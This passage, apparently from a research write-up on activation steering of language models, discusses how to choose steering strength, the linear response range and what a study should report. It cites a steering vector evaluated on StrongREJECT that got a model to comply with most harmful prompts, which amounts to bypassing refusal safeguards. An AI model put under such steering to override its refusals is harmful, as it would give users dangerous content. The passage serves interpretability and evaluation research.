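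Adapting the strength to each prompt can also help for reasons unrelated to linearity. Bodin and colleagues counted a prompt as changed if any tested strength produced the desired behaviour without degeneration. By that measure, the vector in the StrongREJECT table worked on an average of 93% of harmful prompts across two benchmarks. At a single strength of 8, compliance was 85% on one benchmark and 75% on the other. Some of the difference comes from prompts that need different strengths. To test whether the radius is a good way to choose those strengths, one could compare it with another adaptive rule that produces the same average push.

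The difference in baselines may explain why the two tests disagree. Using the radius to set the strength did worse than a fixed strength that had apparently been tuned for unlearning, and better than one that was probably too strong for persona steering. Neither result supports using the radius to choose a strength for deployment.

### Choosing and reporting a strength

Anyone deploying a steering vector should set a target for the behaviour and a minimum standard for fluency, then choose a strength by testing several on one set of prompts and check it on another set. If no strength meets both requirements, the vector needs to change. This procedure does not require the response to be linear.

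The linear range matters for explaining or predicting the effect of steering. Within it, the gradient accounts for nearly all of the change in the readout, so one can predict the result of halving the strength without another run. A strength outside the range may work just as well, but the gradient at the unsteered hidden state doesn't explain why. In their work on sharp directions, Azizi and colleagues state their curvature bounds for a strength of 1 and rely on tests of generated text at higher strengths.

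A steering study could report both kinds of evidence in a few entries:

- **Relative push:** its average and its spread across tokens.
- **Layer:** where the push enters the model, and at which tokens.
- **Readout:** for example, the difference between two named logits.
- **Tolerance:** for example, a relative linearity error of 10%.
- **Share of inputs inside the range:** the percentage of prompts that stay within the tolerance at the chosen strength.
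- **Behaviour and fluency:** both results at the chosen strength, including the share of degenerate answers and the judge used.

For the StrongREJECT vector at a nominal strength of 8, we could fill in the layer (16), the length of the added vector (9.1), the compliance rate (85%) and the share of degenerate answers (2%). The entry still needs the lengths of the hidden states and a linearity test on a continuous readout.
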